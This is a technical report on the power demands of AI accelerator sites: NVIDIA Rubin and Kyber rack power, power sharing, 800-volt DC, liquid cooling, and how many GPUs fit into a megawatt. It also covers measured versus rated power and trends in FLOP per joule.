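NVIDIA projects that MaxLPS will fit up to 40% more Rubin GPUs into the same site power, and its specification for a 100-megawatt site assumes the method. The evidence so far comes from inference workloads. In a test with DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA cut the power it had to provide for each Vera Rubin rack from 136 kilowatts to 101 with no loss of throughput, enough to fit 35% more racks into the same power. A later version of NVIDIA's overview adds that "Vera Rubin testing remains in progress". The power software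 is a developer preview, and NVIDIA tells customers not to use it in production outside an authorised collaboration.

NVIDIA acknowledges that training leaves less headroom than inference, and expects sites that begin with mostly training to install fewer racks at first. Under Max-P, each GPU and its share of the rack's other equipment need roughly 3.15 kilowatts. If the whole 40% came from sharing power, that would fall to an average of 2.25 kilowatts. The other equipment takes about 0.85 kilowatts, which would leave 1.4 for the GPU, well below even Max-Q. Inference GPUs can run on that average because they often wait for memory and are busy at different times. In a large training run, all the GPUs work on the same step at once, so there is little unused power to share.

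Meta's experience with a similar system suggests a much smaller gain for training. Its Dimmer software lets GPUs run at higher power limits and gradually lowers those limits when a shared switchboard nears its capacity. It spreads the cuts over many GPUs because one slow GPU holds up a whole synchronous training job. Ardestani and colleagues put the gain from Dimmer at about 2% of cluster throughput. Meta had already gained about 10% from planning for 960 watts and another 2% from the later increase to 1,020, so it had used some of the slack that MaxLPS would exploit.

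### When a power cap pays

Capping power helps when an operator can get more chips than it has power to run. In Meta's simulations, the 1,000-watt limit raised the cluster's throughput by 9%, but only with about 15% more GPUs. An operator that can't get the extra GPUs should run at full power, because the cap would cut its throughput by 5% and leave power unused.

Saving on electricity is seldom a good reason to cap a GPU's power. Suppose a GPU and its share of the rack cost $50,000 and last five years, or $10,000 a year, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Saving 200 watts all year is worth about $140, while losing 5% of the machine's output wastes $500 of its annual cost. *AI Application Benchmarking* also warns that lost throughput on expensive accelerators can outweigh a moderate gain in efficiency.

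For a power-limited site, the alternative to buying more GPUs is finding more power. Buying 15% more GPUs to get 9% more throughput is a poor return, but it may still be attractive to a company that would otherwise wait years for a larger grid connection. The gain may also be somewhat below 9%, because Meta assumed that throughput grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, and larger training jobs usually lose some time to communication.

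Because the power limits are software settings, an operator can run a site's first racks under Max-P and switch to Max-Q when the rest are installed. The building still needs enough floor space, cooling and network ports for the larger number of chips. Meta had enough power for 86,000 GPUs at 960 watts each, but installed about 83,000, partly because its network switches couldn't connect more.

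## Racks from tens to hundreds of kilowatts

A rack filled with four of NVIDIA's eight-GPU H100 servers, at up to 10.2 kilowatts each, needs about 41 kilowatts. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack needs up to 227 kilowatts, or 5.6 times as much. It holds 72 GPUs instead of 32, which accounts for a factor of 2.25. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from higher power per GPU, including each GPU's share of the switches, CPUs and other equipment.

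### Rack power by generation

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025) says Blackwell racks draw up to about 120 kilowatts, while Chu and colleagues give 120 to 140 kilowatts for both the GB200 and GB300. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026) gives around 150 kilowatts for the GB300 rack. This higher figure seems more likely at full power, because each of the rack's 72 GPUs draws 200 watts more than in the GB200, which adds 14 kilowatts.

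Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive at the time, gave the first power figure for Kyber, the planned cabinet for 144 Rubin Ultra packages. "Each rack is 600kW," he said in March 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics. In June 2026, TrendForce cited Taiwanese press reports in which institutional investors gave a lower estimate of 450 kilowatts.

| Rack | GPU packages | Rack power | Who gives the figure |
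|---|---|---|---|
| Four H100 servers | 32 | about 41 kW | NVIDIA's rating per server, times four |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | up to about 120 kW | Tom's Hardware |
| | | 120 to 140 kW | Chu and colleagues |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 120 to 140 kW | Chu and colleagues |
| | | about 150 kW | TrendForce |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 180 to 220 kW | Chu and colleagues |
| | | about 225 kW | TrendForce |
| | | 227 kW | NVIDIA |
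| Kyber (planned) | 144 | 450 kW | investors, via TrendForce |
| | | 600 kW | Huang, via Data Center Dynamics |
| | | about 660 kW | TrendForce |

The Kyber figures may describe different designs. Huang presented a package with four compute dies. At the 3,600 watts per package that DIGITIMES expects, 144 packages would draw 518 kilowatts, which is consistent with a rack total of 600 or 660 kilowatts once the CPUs and switches are added. The investors' figure of 450 kilowatts is almost exactly twice the power of a Vera Rubin rack, as one would expect from 144 packages with two dies each. NVIDIA has reportedly switched to two dies, so Kyber may need about a quarter less power than Huang announced.

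### Why NVIDIA packs GPUs so tightly

The same 72 GPUs would be easier to power and cool in several cabinets, but NVIDIA puts them in one because of NVLink. For each Rubin GPU, NVLink can carry 14.4 terabits per second in each direction, nine times the 1.6 terabits per second that the network between racks carries.

The difference matters most for mixture-of-experts models. Their experts sit on different GPUs, so each expert layer has to send every token's data to the GPUs that hold its experts and back. If some of those GPUs are in another rack, the whole group waits for the slower network. SemiAnalysis, in a May 2026 article on 800-volt power, cites chip designer Reiner Pope's point that a single rack therefore limits the size of an expert layer.

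NVLink runs over copper, which works only over short distances at these speeds. A fast signal travels mostly near the surface of the wire, which raises the resistance, and the insulation turns part of the signal into heat. Both losses grow with frequency and length. Chu and colleagues put the reach of Rubin's links at a metre or more, and a plain copper cable is of little use beyond about two metres. A larger NVLink group therefore has to fit into nearly the same space and draw all its power there.

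Optical fibre would remove the distance limit, but the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back use a lot of power. Chu and colleagues give 16 to 17 watts for a transceiver that carries 0.8 terabits per second. Replacing Rubin's copper NVLink with these would take:

- 14.4 ÷ 0.8 = 18 transceivers for each GPU, and another 18 at the switches
- 36 × 16.5 watts ≈ 590 watts per GPU
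- 72 × 590 watts ≈ 43 kilowatts per rack, or 19% on top of the present 227

Co-packaged optics, which puts the optical parts next to the switch chip, uses about 70% less power than separate transceivers in the network between racks. The same saving on NVLink would cut the 43 kilowatts to about 13. NVIDIA plans to use co-packaged optics to join racks into larger NVLink groups, starting with the eight-rack NVL576 it announced in March (SemiAnalysis, 2026).

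### From the grid connection to one volt

Electricity reaches a Rubin GPU in five steps:

1. Transformers lower the site's supply, for example 13,800 volts, to three-phase alternating current (AC) at 415 to 480 volts.
2. Power shelves in the rack convert this to direct current (DC) at 50 volts. The Vera Rubin rack has four shelves of 110 kilowatts, so it can keep running if one fails.
3. A busbar, a thick copper bar running down the rack, carries the 50 volts to the trays.
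4. Converters on each compute board, which holds two GPUs and a CPU, lower the voltage to 12.
5. Regulators next to the chips lower it to about 1 volt.

Engineers keep the voltage high for as much of the route as they can because of resistive loss, the power that a conductor turns into heat:

**loss = current² × resistance = (power ÷ voltage)² × resistance**

Rubin's 4,800-watt compute board would draw 400 amperes at 12 volts and 96 amperes at 50 volts. Resistive losses grow with the square of the current, so they would be about 17 times as large at 12 volts, the factor given earlier. If the path to the board had a resistance of half a thousandth of an ohm, it would lose 80 watts at 12 volts and less than 5 at 50. Over the rack's 36 boards, the difference would be 2.7 kilowatts, or 1.2% of the rack's power.

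Blackwell boards draw about 3,000 watts, and NVIDIA supplied them at 12 volts from a converter elsewhere in the tray. For Rubin, it moved the conversion onto the compute board.

The busbar has the same problem on a larger scale. At 50 volts, 227 kilowatts requires 4,540 amperes. Chu and colleagues report that Rubin's busbar is rated for more than 5,000 amperes, up from 2,900 for Blackwell's, and NVIDIA cools the bar with liquid. A 660-kilowatt rack would require 13,200 amperes, and the same bar would lose more than eight times as much power as in a Vera Rubin rack. NVIDIA estimates that delivering one megawatt at 54 volts requires a 200-kilogram copper busbar, according to *Nvidia to boost AI server racks to megawatt scale* in Tom's Hardware. A gigawatt of such racks would need 200 tonnes of copper for busbars.

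The shelves also take up space. Each is three rack units tall, and a 660-kilowatt rack would need at least six, plus spares, so they would fill at least 18 of the 42 to 48 units in a typical cabinet.

### 800-volt direct current

NVIDIA wants to replace the 50-volt busbar with one at 800 volts DC. Converters near the site's main supply would produce the 800 volts, and the trays would receive it directly. The current for a 660-kilowatt rack would fall from 13,200 amperes to 825.

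NVIDIA first claimed that 800-volt DC could deliver up to 85% more power through the same conductors, with 45% less copper. In October 2025, it raised the claimed power gain to over 150%. These percentages make sense only as comparisons with the AC cables that feed racks today, since a 50-volt busbar converted to 800 volts could carry sixteen times as much power at the same current. Three-phase AC at 415 volts delivers about 240 watts per wire for each ampere, and 800-volt DC delivers 400. The gain is therefore 67%, or 122% if the AC cable also has a neutral wire.

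The larger energy saving comes from removing conversion stages. If each stage loses 2%, five stages deliver 90.4% of the power and three deliver 94.1%, so the same supply could run about 4% more equipment. Using less copper does not by itself save much energy, because the designers of either system would choose conductors thick enough to keep losses small.

Vera Rubin can't get the full benefit of 800-volt power because its trays accept only 50 volts. An operator can put a cabinet of 800-volt power equipment beside the computing racks, but each rack still needs shelves that convert 800 volts to 50. Some customers may choose a rival standard of plus and minus 400 volts from the Open Compute Project, an industry group founded by Meta. High-voltage DC also needs different switches and connectors because an electric arc goes out more easily in AC, where the current drops to zero many times a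 second.

Sources disagree on the timetable. NVIDIA originally planned to deploy the system by 2027. TrendForce expected the power rack to be ready in the third quarter of 2026 as an option for Vera Rubin, with widespread use in 2028. In *NVIDIA AI Server Power Roadmap & Data Center Build Risk* (2026), TrendForce expects the rack to become standard with Rubin Ultra. In July, SemiAnalysis forecast that large-scale use of NVIDIA's native 800-volt design could slip beyond 2028. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp*, reported that forecast but said production would begin in the first quarter of 2027, with the power-supply maker Delta increasing output in the second.

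These forecasts partly cover different milestones, since suppliers can start making power racks in 2027, well before many sites run computing racks that take 800 volts directly. Foxconn is already building a 40-megawatt data centre in Taiwan for 800-volt DC, and NVIDIA lists CoreWeave and Oracle among the cloud companies designing for it.

### Liquid cooling

Air can't carry away this much heat from one rack. Removing 227 kilowatts would take about 12.5 cubic metres of air per second if the air warmed by 15 degrees on its way through. The front of a rack measures roughly 1.3 square metres, so the air would have to move at nearly 10 metres per second. Liquid coolant absorbs more than 3,000 times as much heat per degree as the same volume of air.

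In Blackwell's compute trays, liquid removes about 85% of the heat and fans remove the rest. Rubin's trays have no fans. Their cold plates cover the network cards, storage and power converters as well as the processors, and a manifold in the middle of each tray distributes the coolant.

The coolant may enter at 45°C, which Chu and colleagues consider less novel than many investors did. Blackwell already accepts water above 40°C, and Lenovo and HPE have promoted fully liquid-cooled systems at 45°C since early 2025. However, most Blackwell operators design for water at 20 to 30°C.

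Warm coolant reduces the need for chillers, but it can absorb less heat before it gets too hot. Chu and colleagues expect Rubin to allow return temperatures of up to 65°C. Coolant that enters at 45°C could then warm by 20 degrees, and a 227-kilowatt rack would need about 170 litres a minute. With the 10-degree rise NVIDIA describes, it would need about 340 litres. A 130-kilowatt GB200 rack, where liquid removes 85% of the heat, needs about 85 litres a minute with 25°C water and the same 20-degree rise. The analysts expect the flow per rack to rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5, which fits a return temperature near the upper limit.

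NVIDIA has widened the passages and connectors so that the higher flow doesn't need higher pump pressure. The building still needs larger coolant distribution units, which pump coolant through the racks and transfer its heat to the building's water. One unit now serves about ten GB200 racks. Keeping that ratio with Rubin takes units of more than 2 megawatts, about the most that units installed between racks can handle today.

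### The Kyber delay

Rubin doubled NVLink's speed without adding to the roughly 5,000 copper cables in a Blackwell rack by sending signals in both directions over the same pair of wires. Each end subtracts its own outgoing signal from what it receives. NVIDIA can't double the speed that way again, and Kyber has twice as many GPU packages to connect. According to 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a cabled version of Kyber would need more than 20,000 cables and would severely weaken the signals.

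Kyber therefore replaces the cables with a midplane, a large circuit board in the middle of the rack. The compute trays stand upright and plug into one side, and the switch trays plug into the other. Tom's Hardware describes a board of nearly a square metre with 78 layers, made by bonding three 26-layer boards together. The copper tracks are at most 25 micrometres apart, and their impedance, which determines how much of a signal reflects back, may vary by only 5%.

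In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that manufacturing problems with this board had delayed Kyber by more than a year, to 2028. It also reported that NVIDIA had cancelled the NVL72x2, a stopgap with two current racks back to back. Cloud companies had objected to its "odd design and heavy operational burden", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. The optically linked NVL576 might also be late or ship only in small numbers. SemiAnalysis concluded that NVIDIA had no proven way to build a larger NVLink group for Rubin Ultra in 2027.

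NVIDIA replied that its roadmap was intact, which *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) described as a denial. The article also cited Taiwanese suppliers who thought the problem was unlikely to affect the chips. A week later, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the reported delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

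In November, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reported that NVIDIA's roadmap still had Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, but those dates are for the chips, not the Kyber rack. A Kyber delay seems more likely than not, because SemiAnalysis gives a specific cause and NVIDIA has not publicly contradicted the details.

SemiAnalysis expects NVIDIA to make up for the missing Kyber racks by selling more racks of the present type, some of them with Rubin Ultra. Each package's power would then be limited by the rack's busbar, which can carry 5,000 amperes at 50 volts, or 250 kilowatts. If the other equipment draws about 61 kilowatts, as in a Vera Rubin rack, each of the 72 packages could draw roughly 2,600 watts. Packages that draw 3,600 watts would need a busbar that carries more current or runs at a higher voltage.

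### What density does for FLOP per joule

Packing GPUs more tightly can save power outside the chips, mainly by allowing copper links instead of optical ones, but it does not change the chips' peak FLOP per joule. Dense racks also carry high currents, which give designers a reason to remove conversion stages and shorten the low-voltage wiring, and liquid cooling removes the fans. Each of these changes saves a few percent, and some could also be made in a less dense rack.

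NVIDIA's products suggest that density has little effect on the power needed per GPU. Its liquid-cooled server with eight Rubin GPUs needs about 24 kilowatts, or 3.0 kilowatts per GPU. The NVL72 rack needs 3.15 kilowatts per GPU, partly because it has twice as much external network bandwidth per GPU.

The main benefit for training is therefore higher utilisation. With 72 GPUs on NVLink instead of eight, a job can keep more of its traffic off the slower network, so the GPUs spend less time waiting. The gain should be large for a mixture-of-experts model spread over dozens of GPUs and small for a model that already runs well in groups of eight.

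Density also makes a rack's power draw harder to keep steady. In a large training run, the GPUs all calculate at once and then all exchange data, so their power draw rises and falls together. NVIDIA gives the Vera Rubin rack 20 times as much energy storage as before to smooth these swings.

### Refitting older halls

A hall with 10 megawatts for computing can power about 240 racks of H100 servers, 44 Vera Rubin racks or 15 Kyber racks at 660 kilowatts each. Switching to the denser racks doesn't require more electricity, but the owner has to deliver it to far fewer places. Each Vera Rubin rack takes eight 100-ampere power feeds and a few hundred litres of coolant a minute. A hall designed for air cooling doesn't have the pipes or heavy cabling where these racks need them, and much of its floor would be empty after the refit.

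Many data halls couldn't support 100-kilowatt racks when Blackwell launched, so NVIDIA also sold the GB200 NVL36x2, which split the 72 GPUs between two cabinets. Rubin has no such version. Owners who can't support the full rack can buy eight-GPU Rubin servers and place one or two in each cabinet, but they lose the larger NVLink group and still need liquid cooling.

A hall without a water supply for its racks can use distribution units that blow the heat from the coolant into the room. Chu and colleagues expect these to remain common during the present building boom, because operators care more about speed than about the most efficient design. But the existing air conditioning then has to remove all the heat, which limits how many dense racks the hall can hold.

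An owner who also wants more power has to wait longer. According to TrendForce, by mid-2025 large power transformers took about two and a half years to arrive, and those for the highest-voltage lines took four to five years, roughly twice as long as in 2020.

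## How many accelerators one megawatt of site power supports

One megawatt of site power can run about 230 Rubin packages at full power, or 340 to 435 of the Blackwell GPUs in GB200 racks. It could run 435 Rubin packages or 833 Blackwell GPUs, going by their power ratings alone, if it didn't also have to cover cooling, power conversion, networking, storage, CPUs and switches.

### Where the megawatt goes

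*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) includes an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries cover interruptions, among the conversion stages between the grid and the racks. A large transformer typically loses about 1% of the power, and a UPS that converts all of it to direct current and back loses another 3 to 5%. Ardestani and colleagues put the loss in Meta's rack power supplies at 4%.

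Epoch AI estimates how a site full of GB200 racks divides its power at peak load, using three multipliers:

**site watts per GPU = GPU power × server overhead × other IT overhead × PUE**

1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2,930 W

Server overhead covers the CPUs, NVLink switches and everything else in the GPU racks. Other IT overhead covers the network between racks and the management servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total site power divided by IT power, so it accounts for cooling, lighting and electrical losses outside the IT equipment.

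In Meta's plan for its GB200 cluster, the site has 60 main switchboards rated at about 3 megawatts each, or 180 megawatts in all. Meta budgeted 2.7 megawatts per switchboard for IT equipment and 0.3 for cooling. The well-known figure of 150 megawatts for this cluster comes from an older IT budget of 2.5 megawatts per switchboard.

| Use of one megawatt | Epoch AI's estimate | Meta's plan |
|---|---|---|
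| Cooling and other loads outside IT | 286 kW | 100 kW |
| Network between racks, storage, other servers | 88 kW | 244 kW |
| CPUs, switches and the rest of the GPU racks | 217 kW | 198 kW |
| GPUs | 410 kW | 459 kW |

Meta's 100 kilowatts exclude transformer losses, which occur before the switchboards. Its 244 kilowatts include several uses of power that Epoch AI's multiplier largely omits. Meta set aside 10% of server power for storage and CPU servers that prepare data, 3% for cooling units beside the racks, and 10 megawatts for what it calls region turn-up. The network between racks takes another 8 to 9% of the 150 megawatts, partly because Meta gave each GPU twice the bandwidth of NVIDIA's reference design. Epoch AI took its 14% from such a reference design, and a working training site probably needs more.

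### Power usage effectiveness

Published PUE figures for AI sites range from about 1.1 to 1.4, largely because some are annual averages and others are peaks. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) uses an average of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities in 2023 and 1.10 for 2025. The 2025 value is an extrapolation, calculated by subtracting a fixed amount from the trend for all data centres. Epoch AI's peak figure of 1.4 is the mean of two values: 1.44 from an Uptime Institute sample of large data centres, and 1.35 from SemiAnalysis for sites with NVIDIA's AI chips.

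A site's peak power draw limits how many accelerators it can hold, though the annual average is the right figure for estimating its electricity bill. Chillers use the most power on the hottest afternoons, when the site must still stay within the limit of its connection. Meta's cooling load briefly exceeded the planned level in summer.

Sites that cool with warm liquid should have a lower peak PUE. Meta's plan implies 1.11, excluding transformer losses. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) puts IT equipment at up to 90% of a site's load, and 90% also gives 1.11. A peak of 1.1 to 1.2 seems reasonable for a new liquid-cooled site in a mild climate, and nearer 1.35 for one that depends on chillers.

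PUE can also hide part of the benefit of liquid cooling, because fans inside a server count as IT power while pumps outside the racks count as overhead. Suppose a site uses 100 megawatts for IT, including 10 for fans, and 20 for everything else. Its PUE is 1.2. If liquid cooling replaces the fans with 3 megawatts of pumps, total power falls from 120 megawatts to 113, but PUE rises to 1.26. Site watts per accelerator avoid this problem because they include both fans and pumps.

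### Site watts per accelerator

The next table starts from the rated power of a server or rack divided by its number of GPUs. An eight-GPU H100 server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts and a Vera Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts. For the GB200, Epoch AI's server multiplier implies 132 kilowatts per rack. The site figures add 14% for other IT equipment, then multiply by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.4.

| Accelerator | Server or rack watts per GPU | Site watts per GPU | GPUs per megawatt |
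|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,275 | 1,600 to 2,030 | 490 to 625 |
| GB200 | 1,830 | 2,300 to 2,930 | 340 to 435 |
| Rubin, Max-P | 3,150 | 3,950 to 5,030 | 200 to 255 |
| Rubin, Max-Q | 2,650 | 3,330 to 4,230 | 235 to 300 |

Other estimates of rack power change these values somewhat. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) uses 120 kilowatts for the GB200 rack and 220 for Rubin, or 1,670 and 3,060 watts per GPU. It also warns against treating the total capacity of a rack's power shelves, 440 kilowatts for Rubin, as the rack's power draw.

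Two large H100 and GB200 clusters are near the low end of the range. Pilz and colleagues list xAI's Colossus at 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts, or 1,500 watts per chip. They calculated the power of most systems in their dataset from chip counts, so this figure may not be independent evidence. Meta's cluster has 83,000 GPUs on 180 megawatts, or 2,170 watts per GPU. Meta limits each GPU to 1,020 watts, which explains part of the difference from Epoch AI's figure of 2,930 watts.

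A single multiplier for all chips is becoming less accurate because GPUs use a growing share of server or rack power. Total server or rack power is 1.8 times GPU power for the H100, 1.5 times for the GB200, and 1.4 times for Rubin. Epoch AI multiplies chips' power ratings by 2.5 to estimate the power needs of all AI chips sold. For Rubin at 2,300 watts, this would give 5,750 watts, well above the range in the table.

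### Two designs for Rubin sites

Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* fits 1,152 GPUs into each 5 megawatts, or 4,340 watts per GPU. NVIDIA lists 40,000 GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts per GPU. NVIDIA's site therefore holds 74% more GPUs per megawatt, with the same chip in the same rack.

Supermicro's number is close to what the ratings imply. Its 1,152 GPUs fill 16 racks, and the company sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack, so the racks need 3.63 megawatts. The other 1.37 megawatts is far too much for networking and storage alone, so the 5-megawatt total almost certainly includes cooling. If other IT equipment takes 14% of rack power, the implied PUE is 1.21, though some of that overhead may come from rounding up to 5 megawatts.

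The 40,000 GPUs in NVIDIA's specification can't all run at full power at once. They fill about 556 racks, which would draw 126 megawatts under Max-P and 106 megawatts under Max-Q, not counting cooling or the network between racks. The specification is based on the racks sharing power through MaxLPS.

MaxLPS accounts for up to a factor of 1.4 in the 1.74-fold difference between the two designs. Without it, NVIDIA's site would hold about 28,600 GPUs in 397 racks. These would draw 90 megawatts under Max-P, leaving only 10 for everything else, or 76 under Max-Q, leaving a more ordinary 24. Most likely, then, Supermicro plans for Max-P, while NVIDIA starts from something like Max-Q and adds 40% more GPUs because they share power.

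Even with a low overhead of 14% for other IT and a PUE of 1.1, NVIDIA's design leaves an average of 144 kilowatts per rack. After the CPUs, switches and other parts of the rack draw their power, each GPU gets about 1,140 watts, half its maximum. NVIDIA's test with DeepSeek-R1 showed that this can be enough for inference. NVIDIA advises designers to size the wiring and cooling at each rack for Max-P, but the building's water loop only for Max-Q. A site built this way could not remove the heat if every rack ran under Max-P for long.

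NVIDIA lists the site's speed as 1.4 zettaFLOP/s (1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s) in dense NVFP4 and 0.7 in FP8, which are one GPU's peak ratings multiplied by 40,000. At Supermicro's 4,340 watts per GPU, 100 megawatts would power about 23,000 GPUs under Max-P, with a combined NVFP4 peak of 0.8 zettaFLOP/s. An operator could instead run all 40,000 at much lower power and might get more than 0.8 zettaFLOP/s, but not the listed 1.4.

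Supermicro's design is the better guide for a training site. It supports 230 packages per megawatt under Max-P and, with the same overhead, would support about 270 under Max-Q.

### Rated and measured power

These counts use rated power, but real equipment usually draws less. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power draw of one eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The researchers read the server's power from the rack's distribution unit every minute while it trained an image classifier, fine-tuned a Llama2-13b-based model to answer questions about pictures, and ran stress tests.

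| Workload | Median power | Share of the 10.2 kW rating |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | 18% |
| Image classifier, 512 images per batch | 4.68 kW | 46% |
| Image classifier, 4,096 images per batch | 6.26 kW | 61% |
| Llama2-13b | 7.92 kW | 78% |
| Stress test of GPUs and CPUs | 8.43 kW | 83% |

The highest reading in any test was 8.48 kilowatts. At that level, six such servers would draw as much power as five running at their rated power.

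The server used more energy in the run that drew less power. With small batches, the image classifier kept the GPUs only 36% busy and needed 123 kilowatt-hours to finish. With large batches, the server drew a third more power but finished in a fifth of the time, so it used 30 kilowatt-hours.

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines the Brookhaven data with measurements from multi-server benchmark runs by the company Sustainable Metal Cloud, because tests on a single server can't show what happens when many have to exchange data. Servers averaged no more than 76% of their rated power, even during intensive training. Estimates based on rated power were wrong by 27 to 37%, compared with about 11% for a model based on the arithmetic each server performed.

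Those multi-server measurements came from MLPerf Power, an industry benchmark for energy use. For training, each participant logs the power of its servers, measures or estimates the power of the network switches, and adds up the energy used between the start and end of the run (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024, *MLPerf Power*). The total excludes separate storage servers and any cooling outside the servers. Tschand and colleagues call it a myth that ratings reflect actual power use, partly because power-supply ratings include margins for spikes and redundancy.

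Their results for Llama2-70b show that lower power per accelerator doesn't necessarily mean better efficiency. With 64 times as many accelerators, training took 93% less time but used 3.8 times as much energy. Average power therefore rose about 54-fold, so power per accelerator fell by roughly 15%. But the run was only about 14 times as fast, so each accelerator did less than a quarter as much useful work per second.

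The H100's 76% is probably too low for Rubin. If the eight H100s drew their full 5.6 kilowatts in the stress test, the rest of the server drew 2.8 of the 4.6 kilowatts its rating allows. Most of the gap between measured and rated power was then in the fans, CPUs and other parts. In a Vera Rubin rack, these parts account for only about 850 of the 3,150 watts per GPU. If they draw the same fraction of their rated power as in the H100 server, and the GPUs again reach their limit, measured power would be about 90% of the rating.

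Other evidence suggests that GPUs themselves have little power headroom in training. Vercellino and colleagues cite the POLCA study of language models in cloud data centres, which found about 3% headroom in training, compared with about 21% in inference.

Before its racks arrived, Meta budgeted less power for them than their components could draw at maximum. The maximum power of every component in a rack of 36 GPUs added up to 72 kilowatts. Meta multiplied each component's maximum by its expected use, which gave 56 kilowatts, then subtracted about 10% because the components rarely peak together. The resulting budget was 49 kilowatts per rack, or 1,370 watts per GPU.

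Checking that budget was difficult because the sensors in the rack power supplies consistently read too high. Ardestani and colleagues compared their readings with those from an oscilloscope and from sensors in the panels that feed groups of racks. The 70th percentile of each minute's rack readings matched the panel readings best, so Meta used that instead of the maximum.

### Redundancy and stranded capacity

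A site also can't assign all its power to accelerators, because operators keep spare capacity so that equipment can fail or undergo maintenance without stopping the computers. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that US data centres use only about 50% of their grid connection capacity on average, because of redundancy and maintenance. They call this figure poorly documented, and it covers data centres of every kind. A campus built for training can use much more of its connection, but each megawatt of grid connection still supports less than a megawatt of load.

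Other capacity is stranded, meaning it is available but not where it is needed. Each of Meta's switchboards feeds its own set of racks, and GPU, network and storage racks don't divide evenly among them. The average switchboard had 160 kilowatts to spare, but 13% had less than 50 kilowatts. The spare power across 60 switchboards totals 9.6 megawatts, enough for about 4,400 more GPUs if Meta could pool it. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that 5 to 10% of capacity is stranded.

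Moving the GPU racks would mean re-laying a lot of optical fibre. Raising GPU power limits only where there is spare power wouldn't speed up a job that spans the whole site, because the job runs only as fast as its slowest GPUs.

### Power swings in synchronised training

*A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that the power of a training site rises and falls with its accelerators because they work in step. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large cluster's load may drop by 80 to 95% in a fraction of a second. These drops happen every few seconds at the end of a training step, and less predictably when a run saves its state or a fault stops it.

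The swings are visible on the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a cycle of about 0.4 hertz, or one swing every 2.5 seconds, in a year of grid measurements by the utility Dominion. Engineers first mistook it for a stability problem. A GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, but its power supply reacts more slowly, so the change takes roughly 50 milliseconds to appear in the whole site's power draw.

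That is still far faster than some grid operators allow. Song and colleagues report limits of 10 megawatts per minute in Alberta and 60 in Denmark. Suppose a 100-megawatt cluster's power draw drops by 80 megawatts. Covering a one-second gap between steps takes only 22 kilowatt-hours of storage, although it must absorb and release power very quickly. If the run stops altogether, bringing the load down at 10 megawatts per minute takes eight minutes, and the site has to store about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in batteries or dissipate it as heat.

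Meta smooths the power swings with software that runs meaningless calculations on the tensor cores whenever the training job leaves them idle, and backs off when it detects that the job needs them. The software can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the pulses from a cluster-wide training run. But the extra calculations use electricity without contributing to training, and they keep the site's power draw close to its peak all the time, so the operator can't count on the run's lower average power to make room for more GPUs.

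## How fast efficiency has improved and what could slow it

Published estimates of how fast AI chips gain efficiency range from 26% to 72% a year. They differ mainly because they cover different number formats and chips. From the H100 to Rubin, peak FLOP per joule grew by 28% a year in FP8 but only 5% in BF16.

### Published trend rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 43 machine-learning accelerators in 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers only the leading GPUs and TPUs. Pilz and colleagues divided each AI supercomputer's peak speed by the power of its entire site.

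Three papers from 2026 add other series. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues) follows NVIDIA's fastest data-centre GPU of each year. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues) uses an energy trend to work out when generating an image again becomes cheaper than storing it. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues) compares five generations of Google's training chips.

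| Source | What it covers | Years | Growth in FLOP per joule, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 43 accelerators, FP32 | 2010–2023 | 26% |
| Pilz and colleagues | Leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit, all site power | 2019–2025 | 34% |
| Epoch AI | Leading GPUs and TPUs | to 2024 | 40% |
| Jouppi and colleagues | Five TPU generations, BF16 | 2017–2025 | 40% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs, FP16 | 2016–2024 | 45% |
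| Jouppi and colleagues | Five TPU generations, shortest format | 2017–2025 | 52% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA's fastest GPU each year, 16-bit once available | 2007–2025 | 55% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs, shortest format | 2016–2024 | 72% |

Growth of 26% a year doubles efficiency every three years. The 72% figure often appears as 42% because Zheng and colleagues report the annual fall in energy per operation. If each operation takes 42% less energy than a year earlier, a joule powers 1 ÷ 0.58 = 1.72 times as many operations.

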